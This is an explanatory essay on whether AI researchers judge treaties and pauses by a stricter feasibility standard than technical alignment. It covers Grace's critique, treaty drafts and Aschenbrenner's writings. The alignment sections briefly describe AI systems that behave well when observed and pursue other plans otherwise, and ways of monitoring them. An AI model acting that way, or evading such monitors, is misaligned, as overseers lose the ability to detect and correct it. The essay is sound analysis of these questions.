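# Do AI researchers judge international coordination and technical alignment by the same standard of feasibility?

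## What is the accusation of a double standard?

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity mostly discuss two ways of avoiding it. Researchers can learn to build very capable AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their developers or users intend, which the field calls alignment. Or companies and states can agree to limit, slow or stop the development of dangerous systems, which is called coordination. Some critics within the field accuse technical researchers of judging these plans by different standards. They say the researchers dismiss treaties and slowdowns as unrealistic, then devote their careers to alignment methods that nobody has shown will work. Others have since quoted the version of this accusation in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) by Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course and effects of AI.

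She presents it as an imagined conversation, condensed from years of talk around her. Some people say that AI might kill everyone, so they should design a godlike AI of perfect goodness to prevent that. Others say this sounds extremely ambitious. The first group agrees, but replies that the problem is important and that they are very clever, so it could work. After a decade and a half of work, they decide it is too hard and give up. The others then ask whether someone should try to stop the dangerous AI from being built. The first group objects that this would mean coordinating a great many people. They say they may be arrogant enough to think they could build a machine that takes over the world and turns it into a paradise, but they "aren't delusional".

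Grace writes that "maybe" her strongest view is that people should not hold coordination and technical alignment to "such different standards of ambition". She grants that anyone trying to slow AI down to good effect would face substantial difficulties. But she doubts that these are much larger than the difficulties of designing acceptably safe versions of machines that could take over the world, before anyone else designs dangerous versions. She calls it "very non-obvious" that coordination is much harder, though she does not claim that it is easy, or even easier than alignment.

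She cautions that she has only "a one-person window into" the large AI safety community, and that people in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley may have had a different experience. She acknowledges that researchers pay serious attention to some related ideas, such as moving effort from riskier lines of research to safer ones, or coordinating later, when systems are ready for release. But she has not seen them consider slowing AI now, under that name. Her first guess is a strong "probably" on whether to attempt some of it, though she ends by saying that she could go either way on particular measures and mainly wants people to think about them.

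Grace was not the first to complain. The *Slowing Down AI* index page on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong, lists a post by the pseudonymous writer lc from April 2022, eight months before hers. Grace agrees with lc that something close to a taboo had kept people from discussing slowing down AI. On the index, lc's post has 679 points from readers' votes and Grace's has 551. These scores are weak evidence of what working researchers believed, but they do suggest that many people around the forum were ready to hear the subject discussed.

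### The two routes

The alignment route means solving alignment before anyone builds systems dangerous enough to need it. The coordination route means agreeing not to build them until it is safe. Both make sense only to someone who thinks the danger is real. That danger usually involves superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In Grace's summary of the standard argument, superhuman artificial agents will not have acceptable values, they will act aggressively on the values they do have, and sooner or later this will annihilate humanity. Even without malice, a system whose goals leave out human survival might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

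People dispute whether this would happen. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found the central thesis of a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, unproven. The reviewer thought it depended on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Uncertainty about how hard alignment is weakens the case that disaster is coming, but it also makes a career in alignment a reasonable gamble. People who think the danger is negligible have no need for either technical alignment or international coordination, so the accusation of a double standard does not apply to them.

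People use "coordination" to mean very different undertakings, and much of the disagreement comes from this. One of the most demanding is a halt, an agreed stop to the development of more capable AI until it can continue safely. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025) drew on research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, to outline a treaty for such a halt. An international body would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict some research. Scher concedes that verifying that the other parties comply is a problem, especially where inspectors would have to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

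Grace considers a wider range of ways to slow AI. They include a general loss of speed, such as a fall in funding would cause, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, and a halt to particular categories of research until there is strong confidence in their safety. Legislators could bring these about, but so could funders, or laboratories that agree on a shared rule for when to pause. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she says she has little evidence for this. Someone who calls coordination hopeless with Scher's treaty in mind is therefore not contradicting her.

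The word "tractable" causes similar trouble. In this literature it refers to how much of a problem a given amount of extra effort would solve. A huge problem can be tractable if a few more people could solve a noticeable part of it, and a small one can be intractable if nobody knows where to start. Grace's sentence about the "scale of difficulty" concerns the whole problem, but a programmer choosing a job wants to know what one more programmer could add. The programmer might accept everything Grace says about the two mountains and still reasonably conclude that alignment is where one more programmer is useful.

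### Three versions of the charge

Grace's essay runs together several complaints that need different evidence.

One version of the accusation concerns the burden of proof. On this version, a person who proposes a treaty must show in advance that it would work, while a person who proposes an alignment technique need only show that it is worth trying. Grace comes close to this when she observes that campaigning for slower AI means getting in the way of someone else's project, which can feel as though it carries "a higher burden of proof than just working on your own thing". That feeling has some basis, since anyone who wants to stop other people from doing what they like owes them a justification, and a researcher working quietly on alignment owes nobody much. But that justification concerns whether the restriction would be right, so the need for it is no reason to demand stronger evidence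 that the restriction could be achieved.

A version of the same complaint comes from people interested in law. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "widespread belief" that international AI treaties are impossible and that no country can regulate AI domestically either. According to the post, the people who believe this are typically not lawyers and tend to assume that only the United States can shape international law. This too is one person's impression. If it is accurate, though, the believers have a lot to prove themselves, because "impossible" is a much stronger claim than "unlikely". Grace pressed the point again in *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026). She wrote that common wisdom holds that coordinating not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard, and that this sounds believable in the abstract, with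 talk of geopolitics and arms races. She asked what the difficulty was in practice. She allowed that an average person would face obstacles, but noted that four of the people apparently giving way to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

Another version of the accusation, the one Grace states most directly, concerns ambition. Here both routes look very hard to everyone, but Grace says researchers meet "mountainous challenges" in technical work with enthusiasm for efforts to match, and treat such challenges in politics as a reason not to try. She imagines that Yudkowsky, an early advocate of alignment research, had treated alignment the way researchers treat politics. In 2005 he would have noticed the obstacles and given up, and there would be no AI safety community. This is a fair test of consistency, but it doesn't settle which attitude was the mistake. A person could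 become consistent by trying harder at coordination, as Grace would like, or by concluding that the alignment effort had been overconfident all along.

The accusation also concerns what counts as success. Many alignment researchers have stopped looking for a complete solution and would be glad of a partial one. Grace suspects that people judge slowdowns differently, treating a delay as worthless if it cannot last forever and a regulation as worthless if it would miss some dangerous project. She calls this "very possibly an unfair diagnosis", but a critic can check it by asking the same researcher whether an alignment method that worked on most systems would be useful, and whether a treaty that bound most companies would be.

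The harshest version of the accusation is that people refuse to consider slowing AI. Grace says that people usually answered the idea with "of course not" and then seemed to avoid the subject. She compares this to asking a friend to the beach. Some friends will find a way to go without towels or transport, while others mention a package coming later or a jacket that needs washing, and raise a new problem whenever one is solved. She admits that sometimes the friend just doesn't want to go.

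Grace's own essay weakens this version of the accusation, because it collects what she calls "an abundance of reasons" against slowing AI, and people who offer reasons, even unconvincing ones, have given the question some thought. Several of the reasons come from the blogger Scott Alexander, including that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and leave the lead to somebody worse, and that campaigning for it would alienate friends of the safety community inside AI companies. Other people told her that fast progress now might be smoother and therefore safer. These objections are about whether a slowdown would be good, so people who raise them are not applying a standard of feasibility. Only some of what she heard was about feasibility, such as Alexander's remark that coordinating the whole world seems "wildly tricky", or the view that convincing enough people of the risk is practically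 impossible. Grace answers both kinds of objection, using simple models of racing to question the fear of losing and listing valuable technologies that societies have held back. She also suggests unspoken motives for the resistance.

### Two communities with different assumptions

The gap between technical work and politics was visible before Grace wrote. In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had written about AI risk for years, pointed out that many safety researchers had stopped aiming at a full solution and were looking for partial ones. These would either buy time for global coordination on AI or make a difference only if the world became better at coordinating. He asked who was working directly on bringing about that coordination, and where they discussed it.

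Dai later gained access to a small sample of unpublished papers by governance researchers, who study how laws, institutions and agreements might steer AI. These researchers all seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in technical safety would yield general AI that was both safe and competitive with systems built with less care. Coordination was then needed only to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which developers skimp on safety to get ahead. Technical researchers, meanwhile, were telling each other that even the largest feasible investment might not be enough, and that the world would probably need to stop, limit or slow the development or use of AI at some point. Dai thought his sample was at least somewhat representative and asked others whether his impression was right. One respondent recognized the pattern, and another disputed part of his account.

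If Dai was right, Grace's dialogue is too simple, because some technical researchers in 2019 were not calling coordination delusional. They expected to need it but had left the question of how to get it to others, while governance specialists had left the hard part of alignment to them. A plan that ends in a worldwide pause without explaining how the pause comes about holds coordination to too low a standard, which is a double standard in coordination's favor. One participant in Dai's exchange put the chance of cooperation as extreme as Dai had in mind at about 5 percent, and compared it with rough figures for the kind of AI that would make it necessary. Giving such numbers is a better habit because, although they are guesses, others can ask the person who gives them to defend them and to provide a matching number for alignment.

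The accusation can also be made in the other direction. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a series of brief posts, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects, in a debate about pausing AI, that a number of people seem to regard technical progress on alignment as hopeless. He does not think the evidence can reasonably support that position. A treaty advocate who dismisses every alignment proposal for lack of proof, but does not demand the same proof for the treaty, would be open to the same charge that Grace brings against the other side.

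### What would make the accusation true

Different verdicts on alignment and coordination do not prove a double standard. Suppose a researcher gives alignment a 10 percent chance of arriving in time and a halt a 2 percent chance. Those numbers may be wrong, but they are not inconsistent. The researcher would be applying a double standard if the 2 percent came from requiring a finished treaty text, a working system of verification and the signatures of every nuclear power, while the 10 percent came from a feeling that clever people usually work things out.

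So the evidence has to show the same person, or at least the same argument, judging both routes. Grace writes of "some people", and one of them could be bold about alignment while another is pessimistic about politics, without either being inconsistent. The two judgments also have to answer the same question. A researcher can consistently say that alignment is worth one more year of work and that a permanent worldwide ban is unlikely, because the first claim is about marginal effort and the second is about total success. Finally, there must be no good reason for judging one route more strictly. Alignment research may give quicker feedback, for example, or need fewer people's consent to succeed, and a researcher who cites such a difference is applying one standard to two different cases. The accusation holds if the researcher offers no such reason, or offers one that would count equally against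 the route they prefer.

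## When is it unfair to demand proof of one proposal and not another?

Asking for proof is usually a good habit, but it becomes unfair when someone holds a claim they dislike to a strict standard and spares comparable claims that they accept. Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) calls this an isolated demand for rigor. It opens with the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody steps into the same river twice because everything changes. Alexander imagines him as a cattle rustler in the Old West who tells each rancher that lasting identity is an illusion, so the cow is no longer the one the rancher bought. Heraclitus then deposits his money at the bank and expects the banker to recognize him later as the same man. Alexander doesn't mind philosophers doubting that identity persists, but he objects to Heraclitus doubting it only when he wants other people's cows.

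Another of his examples is closer to a policy dispute. A team of economists reports that minimum wages help the economy, with p < 0.05, which means that a result at least this strong would turn up less than one time in twenty if minimum wages did nothing. A "Science Czar" calls that threshold shoddy and asks for p < 0.01. When the team meets it five years later, the Czar objects that the study is only correlational and asks for a randomized trial. Governments split their countries in half for a decade to run one, and when it favors the minimum wage, he raises concerns about unpublished studies. Each of these objections is sound, and someone who heard only them would think the Czar was careful. But when another team looks at six restaurants in Ohio and finds a nonsignificant trend the other way, he declares the matter closed.

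### Testing for it

These examples suggest a test. One can state the standard without mentioning the proposal under attack, as in "only randomized trials count", and then apply it to a comparable claim that the person demanding proof accepts. If that claim also fails, that person can drop it, relax the standard for both, or give a reason for treating them differently.

The comparison is necessary because almost nothing can withstand unlimited questioning. *Divergence causes isolated demands for rigor* illustrates this with a scientist who reports that a molecule cures brain cancer. A skeptic asks whether it really "cures" the disease or only helped some of the patients. The scientist answers that all fifty patients in the study were free of visible cancer after a month, and the skeptic then questions the number fifty. These may be good questions, but the skeptic could ask them about most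 treatments doctors already use, so when the scientist eventually runs out of answers, that is little evidence against this molecule.

The hard step is choosing a comparable claim, since a speaker can always find some difference between two things. Alexander suggests looking for something like a control group. If he could not assess a mathematical argument for the truth of the Gospels, he would check whether it worked equally well for Mormonism. If it did, a speaker who accepted the argument for the Gospels but rejected Mormonism would be applying too lenient a standard to the Gospels. The same check applies to someone who accepts a favored plan on grounds that would also support a plan they think absurd.

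A person who is strict about everything is not being unfair. Alexander has no complaint against the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the statistics behind intelligence testing, because Shalizi finds nearly everything insufficiently rigorous. Showing that a critic has a double standard also doesn't strengthen the proposal they attacked. The early minimum wage studies are still weak despite the Czar's bias, and anyone who wants to rely on them still has to address his complaints.

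### When unequal standards are reasonable

The most familiar good reason to demand more proof of one proposal than another is that it would do more harm if it failed. Suppose a plan works with probability *p*, bringing a benefit *B* if it works and a harm *H* if it fails. On a simple reckoning, it is worth trying when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit and the harm are equal, the plan needs a better than 50 percent chance of working. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it needs a better than 90 percent chance. So a person who asks for 50 percent confidence in the first case and 90 percent in the second is using the same rule for both. But the rule only works if *B* includes whatever the plan would prevent. A risky drug that would be reckless for a cold can be sensible for a patient who will otherwise die, because the benefit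 includes preventing that death.

Irreversible choices deserve more proof than reversible ones. A town can close a street to cars for a month on a hunch, watch what happens and reopen it. It needs much better evidence before it demolishes the houses there, but not before it surveys the street or draws up plans.

Coercion also raises the burden of proof. An adult may take a food supplement on thin evidence, but a city that adds it to the water supply needs stronger evidence, because residents haven't chosen to take it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* explicitly applies this principle to AI. It places the burden of proof on people who want a moratorium, because governments do not pause most new technologies, and it asks for clear evidence that the benefits would significantly outweigh the costs before anyone lobbies for "such heavy-handed government action".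 Like the burden that Grace associates with getting in the way of other people's projects, this one concerns whether a restriction would be right, not whether it could be achieved. The principle also applies to private projects that impose risks on other people, such as storing explosives in a cellar near neighbors.

Asking for less new proof is also fair when a proposal uses a tested method. An engineer may approve a familiar bridge design after a short review and ask for months of tests on a new material. The standard is the same for both, since earlier bridges have already supplied the evidence for the familiar design. This depends on the earlier successes being of the same kind. An engineer could not infer much about a two-kilometer span from a record of sound footbridges.

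### "Nobody can say what an AI treaty would contain"

Treaties on AI have already been drafted, so the common objection to coordination that nobody knows what a treaty would contain is false if taken literally. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a proposal article by article. It would limit the computing power developers may use, have states regulate systems above a "danger threshold", and commit them to monitoring and to plans for halting dangerous projects quickly. It describes its initial thresholds as imperfect and says they will need to come down as algorithms improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has also drafted treaties, and its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes best-guess numbers in the text.

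The objection makes more sense if it means that nobody can say what governments would agree to. David Manheim, who works on policy for catastrophic risks, replied to this version in March 2026. He accepts that the technical contours of a global AI treaty are unclear but denies that this is an obstacle to negotiating one. He argues that when countries have clear, largely shared goals, negotiation produces strong treaties and settles the details. His model is nuclear arms control, and he cites the recent pandemic treaty as a warning of what happens when governments lack a common aim.

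Manheim acknowledges that important details are missing. Negotiators would have to decide which chips to track, who may use them, how to measure dangerous capabilities, where to set the threshold, and what to do about the most advanced existing systems. He thinks they can start talks, and even sign a treaty, without final answers, since many treaties include a procedure for updating their rules. A reader of his post compared this to trade agreements. Two governments agree in principle to trade more, but each has industries it wants to protect and limits it will not cross. Neither knows the final text in advance, because it depends on what the other will give up. Sometimes no text satisfies both, and the talks fail.

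The objection roughly implies that a plan does not deserve serious effort until someone can say in detail what the finished product would contain. For a critic who works on alignment, or thinks others should, the obvious comparison is the claim that alignment research deserves serious effort.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one of the more careful definitions of a solution. He says people will have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely draw out the agents' main beneficial abilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have not lost control of the world to AI systems seeking power that nobody intended them to have. Any method that produced this result would qualify. He sets aside stricter goals, such as safety that holds for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, safety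 that lets developers keep pace with extremely reckless competitors, and safety that lasts forever. At the start of the sixth essay in the same series, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he says he has written relatively little about technical approaches so far and plans to take them up next. Defining the goal before the methods is sensible, and Manheim recommends the same order for treaties.

People closer to the engineering can say more about particular techniques, but not which combination of them would be enough. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in 2023 that he didn't think anyone had an answer for aligning superintelligence, and proposed working on the easier problem of aligning the next generation of systems. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". This is an informed opinion from someone who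 describes himself as a longtime optimist, and it matters to any estimate of whether alignment will succeed, but it doesn't include a description of the solution.

The companies' own plans are no more complete. Euronews (2025) reported that independent analysts who studied a safety review of eight large AI developers found that none had a testable plan for keeping highly capable AI under human control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produced that review and published a new edition in July 2026. In the new *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, and none scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers strategy, monitoring and technical research. The grades are the panel's judgments of companies, so a good idea at a university might not improve them. They are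 still relevant because the companies would have to put any solution into practice.

So alignment fails the standard too. Its researchers can describe techniques in detail but cannot say which set of them would be sufficient for superintelligence, just as treaty drafters can write detailed clauses but cannot say which set the great powers would accept. A defender of alignment might reasonably answer that research is a way of finding things out, and that nobody should expect to know the result beforehand. Manheim can say the same about negotiation, and anyone who accepts this answer for research needs some further reason to reject it for treaties.

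### Binding other people with vague rules

There is a reason to demand more precision from a treaty proposal than from a research idea. A vague research idea mostly wastes the researcher's own time, while a vague treaty binds other people, some of whom will look for ways around it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* applies this point to proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Some of these proposals define what is banned as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that a rule that depends on the outcome cannot take effect until the outcome has happened, and by then nobody would be left to enforce it.

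Defenders of AI bans with fuzzy definitions point out that courts apply such definitions all the time. The lawyer replies that society can survive mistakes in ordinary law, even tragic ones such as confusing murder with manslaughter. The lawyer also expects an AI ban to take the form of product safety law, with fines that companies can treat as a business expense. Companies would then stay within the letter of the law while avoiding most of what legislators intended, as multinationals do with tax. A ban that companies could "80%" avoid would not be good enough, so the lawyer wants precise limits on the capabilities that come before disaster, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without human help, just as nuclear agreements specify kilograms of plutonium.

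This argument relies on two of the reasons for unequal standards, harm and coercion, and both apply. It also reveals a weakness in Manheim's reply. He expects people to try clever ways around the rules, and says the authorities should tell them to stop and then update the rules. That works if the authorities notice and close a loophole before a developer can use it to build something dangerous, which they might manage with a slow technology. But if a single undetected project could be fatal, an update would come too late, and Manheim's willingness to sign before the details are final looks like the riskiest part of his argument.

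But the lawyer is asking for precision in a rule that is about to bind people. Starting talks binds nobody, and neither does paying specialists to work out where the limits should lie. The lawyer wants more people to do that work, and warns that policymakers will otherwise settle for a crude measure such as computing power, which companies will learn to get around. The lack of a precise text is therefore a reason not to sign or enforce a treaty yet, but not a reason against pursuing one, at least for anyone who supports alignment research that is similarly unfinished. A critic may still doubt that governments share Manheim's goal. That would be a stronger objection, and a complete draft treaty would not answer it.

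The surviving condition also applies to alignment. Studying an unproven method imposes little on anyone, but building a superintelligence that relies on it exposes everyone to the risk that it fails, including people who never agreed to the attempt. It might also be impossible to revise the method afterward. By the lawyer's reasoning, developers who build such a system should be able to state exactly what the method is and what evidence shows that it works.

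The details missing from coordination and alignment proposals also overlap. A halt that lasts until AI development can continue safely needs a definition of "safely", or no one can say when it ends. The Future of Life Institute notes that when leading companies endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, they did not define what would trigger it, what would lift it or who would decide. Lawyers and diplomats could settle what triggers a pause and who decides, but they would need alignment researchers to tell them what should lift it.

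## Do published arguments and surveys show the double standard?

Leopold Aschenbrenner has written at length about both international coordination and technical alignment. He spent a year at OpenAI doing alignment research, and in 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI will soon do the work of human researchers and then greatly surpass them. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" but says he is "incredibly bullish" on the technical tractability of aligning superintelligence. Together, these remarks sound just like the double standard Grace complains about, but the chapters around them are more complicated.

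### Aschenbrenner on treaties

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a safety treaty would need the American and Chinese governments to take superintelligence seriously. But taking it seriously, he argues, would also make them want to win, because they would see that falling a few months behind could leave them permanently weaker than their rival. He therefore expects any agreement in a close race to be extremely unstable, at least around the time superintelligence first arrives. Each side would be tempted to "break out" by starting a crash program and would fear that the other was about to.

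In a footnote, Aschenbrenner explains why nuclear arms control could work anyway. The cuts of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a government that cheated by building more had little to gain, because it would still have faced devastating retaliation. If both had cut to zero, the first to rebuild could have dominated the other. Aschenbrenner thinks limits on superintelligence would resemble the second case, where a little cheating brings a huge advantage. He also cites arms limits from between the world wars, such as the Washington Naval Treaty, as cases where disarmament made a fast-changing situation less stable. He concludes that the odds of a good enough AI treaty "seem slim", and asks how the climate treaties have gone, since he considers climate a dramatically easier problem.

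He has clearly thought about the question, so the harshest version of Grace's accusation, that people refuse to consider slowing AI, does not fit him. But his argument is incomplete because the chapter does not discuss verification. Breakout is only tempting if the cheat can get far enough ahead before the other parties notice and respond. He expects the largest training clusters to need about 100 gigawatts, and a site that size would be hard to hide, which suggests that verification might be feasible. But he also thinks that better algorithms could soon be as useful as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and that spies could steal a finished system outright. A cheat with either advantage might need a much smaller site, which would be easier to hide.

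### The same author on alignment

Aschenbrenner starts *Superalignment*, the chapter on aligning systems smarter than people, by saying that the problem is unsolved and that current methods will not be enough. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI's behavior and training strengthens whatever they approve of. He expects it to fail once the raters cannot judge what they see. For example, if a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a rater would not know whether the code contained a security hole.

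His "default plan" is to muddle through. Researchers would first combine several partial methods to align systems only somewhat smarter than people, and he describes the limits of most of these methods. People can often judge work they could not have produced, and a reviewer can assess in a few hours a paper that took months to write, but he doubts that GPT-3 could have reliably caught a malicious GPT-4. AI assistants could point human reviewers to suspicious lines of code, but he expects this to help less when a system has ideas its reviewers cannot understand. Training a model to be honest about easy problems might also make it honest about hard ones. He and his colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea by having a small model supervise a larger one, and this closed some of the gap between them but "certainly not all". He doubts that anyone will fully reverse-engineer a superhuman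 system, and has more hope for a kind of lie detector that reads a model's internal states.

Researchers would then use millions of copies of these aligned systems to align much smarter ones. Aschenbrenner says there is "no way" that people will manage to align those smarter systems directly. He also asks whether anyone could trust the automated researchers' reports about their own alignment, and whether the automated researchers could keep up with the systems working to make AI more capable.

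He is less optimistic about alignment than "incredibly bullish" suggests, and he does not claim that anyone has shown it will work. He gives the plan "a pretty reasonable shot" at mostly working for somewhat superhuman systems, and calls the next stage scary. In a footnote he says that muddling through is in some sense "a terrible plan", though it may be the only one available. He ends the chapter by warning that people are relying far too much on luck.

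### Where his standards differ

The clearest difference is in how he responds to obstacles. He argues on general grounds that RLHF must fail for superhuman systems, and concludes that researchers need to invent a successor. He says alignment is full of easy problems that nobody has tackled, estimates that perhaps a few dozen people are seriously working on it, and calls for a much larger effort. He also argues on general grounds that an AI treaty would be unstable, but concludes that countries should look for alternatives. He does not list partial measures that might make cheating slower or easier to detect, or ask how many people are working on them. This fits Grace's complaint about ambition fairly well.

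Aschenbrenner might reply that a rival government would try to defeat a treaty, while nature does not try to defeat research. This difference is real for most sciences but smaller for alignment as he describes it, because he thinks a badly trained system might learn to behave well when people are watching and pursue other plans when they aren't. A method for aligning such a system, like a method for inspecting a rival's data centers, has to work even if the system or the rival is trying to deceive the people using it.

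He also compares different things, because his optimism is about the technical tractability of alignment, while his pessimism about treaties covers the whole undertaking, including whether governments would keep their promises. His alignment plan also requires restraint from people, since companies would have to spend a large fraction of their computing power on safety research, perhaps delay for six months at a critical moment, and insist on extremely high confidence before each major increase in capability. He says that no laboratory has shown much willingness to make costly sacrifices for safety. If the plan includes those sacrifices, his doubts about people apply to it as much as to a treaty.

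Aschenbrenner answers that the United States and its allies should be well ahead. He writes that a two-month lead would leave them "no margin at all for safety", while a two-year lead would let them use some of that time to get alignment right. He is consistent here, since he expects a close race to ruin careful alignment work as well as treaties.

He proposes a form of coordination himself. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he calls "the only path that's been shown to work".

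He judges this deal less strictly than the treaty he rejects. The deal depends on a lead that he says the United States will lose unless its laboratories become much more secure. It also requires American leaders to use the lead for safety and China to accept defeat peacefully. In another footnote, he expects everyone to have a big incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival gains a permanent lead. He calls the odds of a treaty slim but gives no odds for this sequence. He also compares the treaty to climate agreements, which he thinks have gone badly, and his deal to nuclear nonproliferation, which he thinks has gone well. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s as rivals, when neither had won.

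Aschenbrenner applies the same theory of competition to both routes, but he is more forgiving of gaps in the plans he favors. One of those plans is diplomatic, so his bias does not simply favor engineering over politics.

### A reply to Yudkowsky

A public exchange in spring 2026 shows a different pattern. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky proposed to address the danger from AI with an international treaty that would control the most powerful computing clusters and that governments would enforce with military strikes if necessary. A critic on LessWrong agreed with him that individual violence against AI researchers is morally wrong and strategically stupid, but argued, for six reasons, that international law could not prevent extinction.

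Some of these are about how states behave. The critic says that powerful countries ignore agreements whenever they want, and gives the example of Ukraine, which surrendered its nuclear warheads in 1994 in return for written guarantees of its sovereignty from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed part of Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The critic also expects the likely enforcers of an AI treaty to make threats and then back down, and governments to see the AI race as one they could win. Experts disagree about the danger, and the critic fears that clear evidence will arrive too late.

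The other objections are about AI itself. Uranium is rare, and enriching it requires large industrial plants that inspectors can recognize, whereas computer chips are everywhere, and a determined country might spread its training over tens of thousands of ordinary servers. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. The critic also argues that a flawed treaty could be worse than none, because careful developers would stop while authoritarian states secretly continued. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a germ weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people, from 1975 until the early 1990s.

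The critic concludes that nobody has a good solution and that people should search for one more widely and more desperately, without claiming that alignment research will succeed. This is unusually modest compared with the pair of opinions in Grace's dialogue. But the critic asks whether a finished treaty would work, and asks only whether more searching would be useful. Almost any unsolved problem looks more promising by the second test. Supporters of a treaty could also ask for a wider search, for example for ways to detect training on scattered servers.

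One of the six objections does justify a stricter standard, because a bad treaty could hand the lead to a dictatorship. A reader of the exchange pointed out that the critic must still compare this harm with the harm of having no treaty. The reader asked what would follow if a treaty raised the chance of a terrible future under an autocracy by 1 percent but lowered the chance of an equally terrible future from the AI race by 5 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but the critic's examples of cheating are not enough to settle such a comparison. The same reader took the wider search to mean far more technical safety research, and doubted that this was harmless either. RLHF began as safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT possible. Aschenbrenner makes the same point in a footnote.

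The critic's treatment of nuclear weapons is harder to defend. North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway, and the critic infers that the treaty stopped only countries that were not very motivated. By this reasoning, any country that obeyed the treaty must have been unmotivated, so compliance could never show that the treaty worked. The reader noted that North Korea's first nuclear test came 21 years after it signed, which suggests that the treaty may have slowed even a very motivated government.

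A skeptic can apply the same reasoning to alignment by saying that any method that works on today's AI systems works only because those systems are too weak to resist it. Some pessimists do say this, and they may be right, because the methods are meant for a kind of system that does not exist yet. But anyone who uses this reasoning against treaties should also accept it against alignment research, or explain why the cases differ.

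Another reader tested the claim that international law is largely a fiction by applying the same standard to domestic law. Many countries enforce some laws inconsistently, yet people do not conclude that legislation is pointless. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a national government usually has police who are stronger than the people they arrest, while no one has that kind of power over the United States or China.

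### What alignment researchers told a survey

The views of Aschenbrenner and an anonymous critic do not show how common those attitudes are among researchers. In spring 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, and Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited nearly all of the respondents by posting on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to AI safety organizations for each eligible participant. The respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Most were under 30, and 18 percent said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organization.

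In a survey reported by Berg and colleagues, researchers rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. They generally did not believe that alignment research is "on track to solve alignment". Berg and colleagues interpret these answers as being about whether a solution would arrive before AGI. Researchers also doubted that current work covered enough of the plausible approaches. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development.

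In these results, the field appears neither confident about alignment nor dismissive of slowing down. Many respondents must have both doubted that alignment is on track and supported a slower pace. If 60 percent rejected the "on track" statement, for example, and two-thirds supported a slower pace, at least about 27 percent did both. Such people might conclude that the world needs a treaty, as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when they moved away from alignment work. They might also want more alignment research, as Berg and colleagues recommend.

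But someone can support a slowdown without expecting one. A researcher can want a worldwide pause, think it has a 1 percent chance of happening, and keep working on alignment. The researchers gave a forecast about alignment and a preference about pausing, so their answers cannot show whether they judged the feasibility of both by the same standard.

The sample also has limits. LessWrong readers had been arguing about slowing AI since at least 2022, and alignment researchers who never visit the site were unlikely to see the survey. The results are more than two years old and predate the 2026 letter in which employees of AI companies asked for coordination. Some respondents have probably changed their minds.

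The survey does give a reason to be cautious about impressions like Grace's, which came from conversations with people around her. Respondents gave their own views and also predicted their colleagues' answers. They were good at guessing which research directions their colleagues found promising but wrong about some other opinions. For instance, most did not expect AGI within five years but thought the community as a whole did. If researchers can misjudge their colleagues this badly on timelines, they may also misjudge how many colleagues think coordination is hopeless.

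### Surveys of the wider field

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of those who described their work were academics. The 10 percent response rate is a serious limitation, because people who answer questions about catastrophic risk may care about it more than those who ignore the email.

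In Field's survey, 77 percent of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about. People who hold either of these last two views have little reason to compare international coordination with technical alignment.

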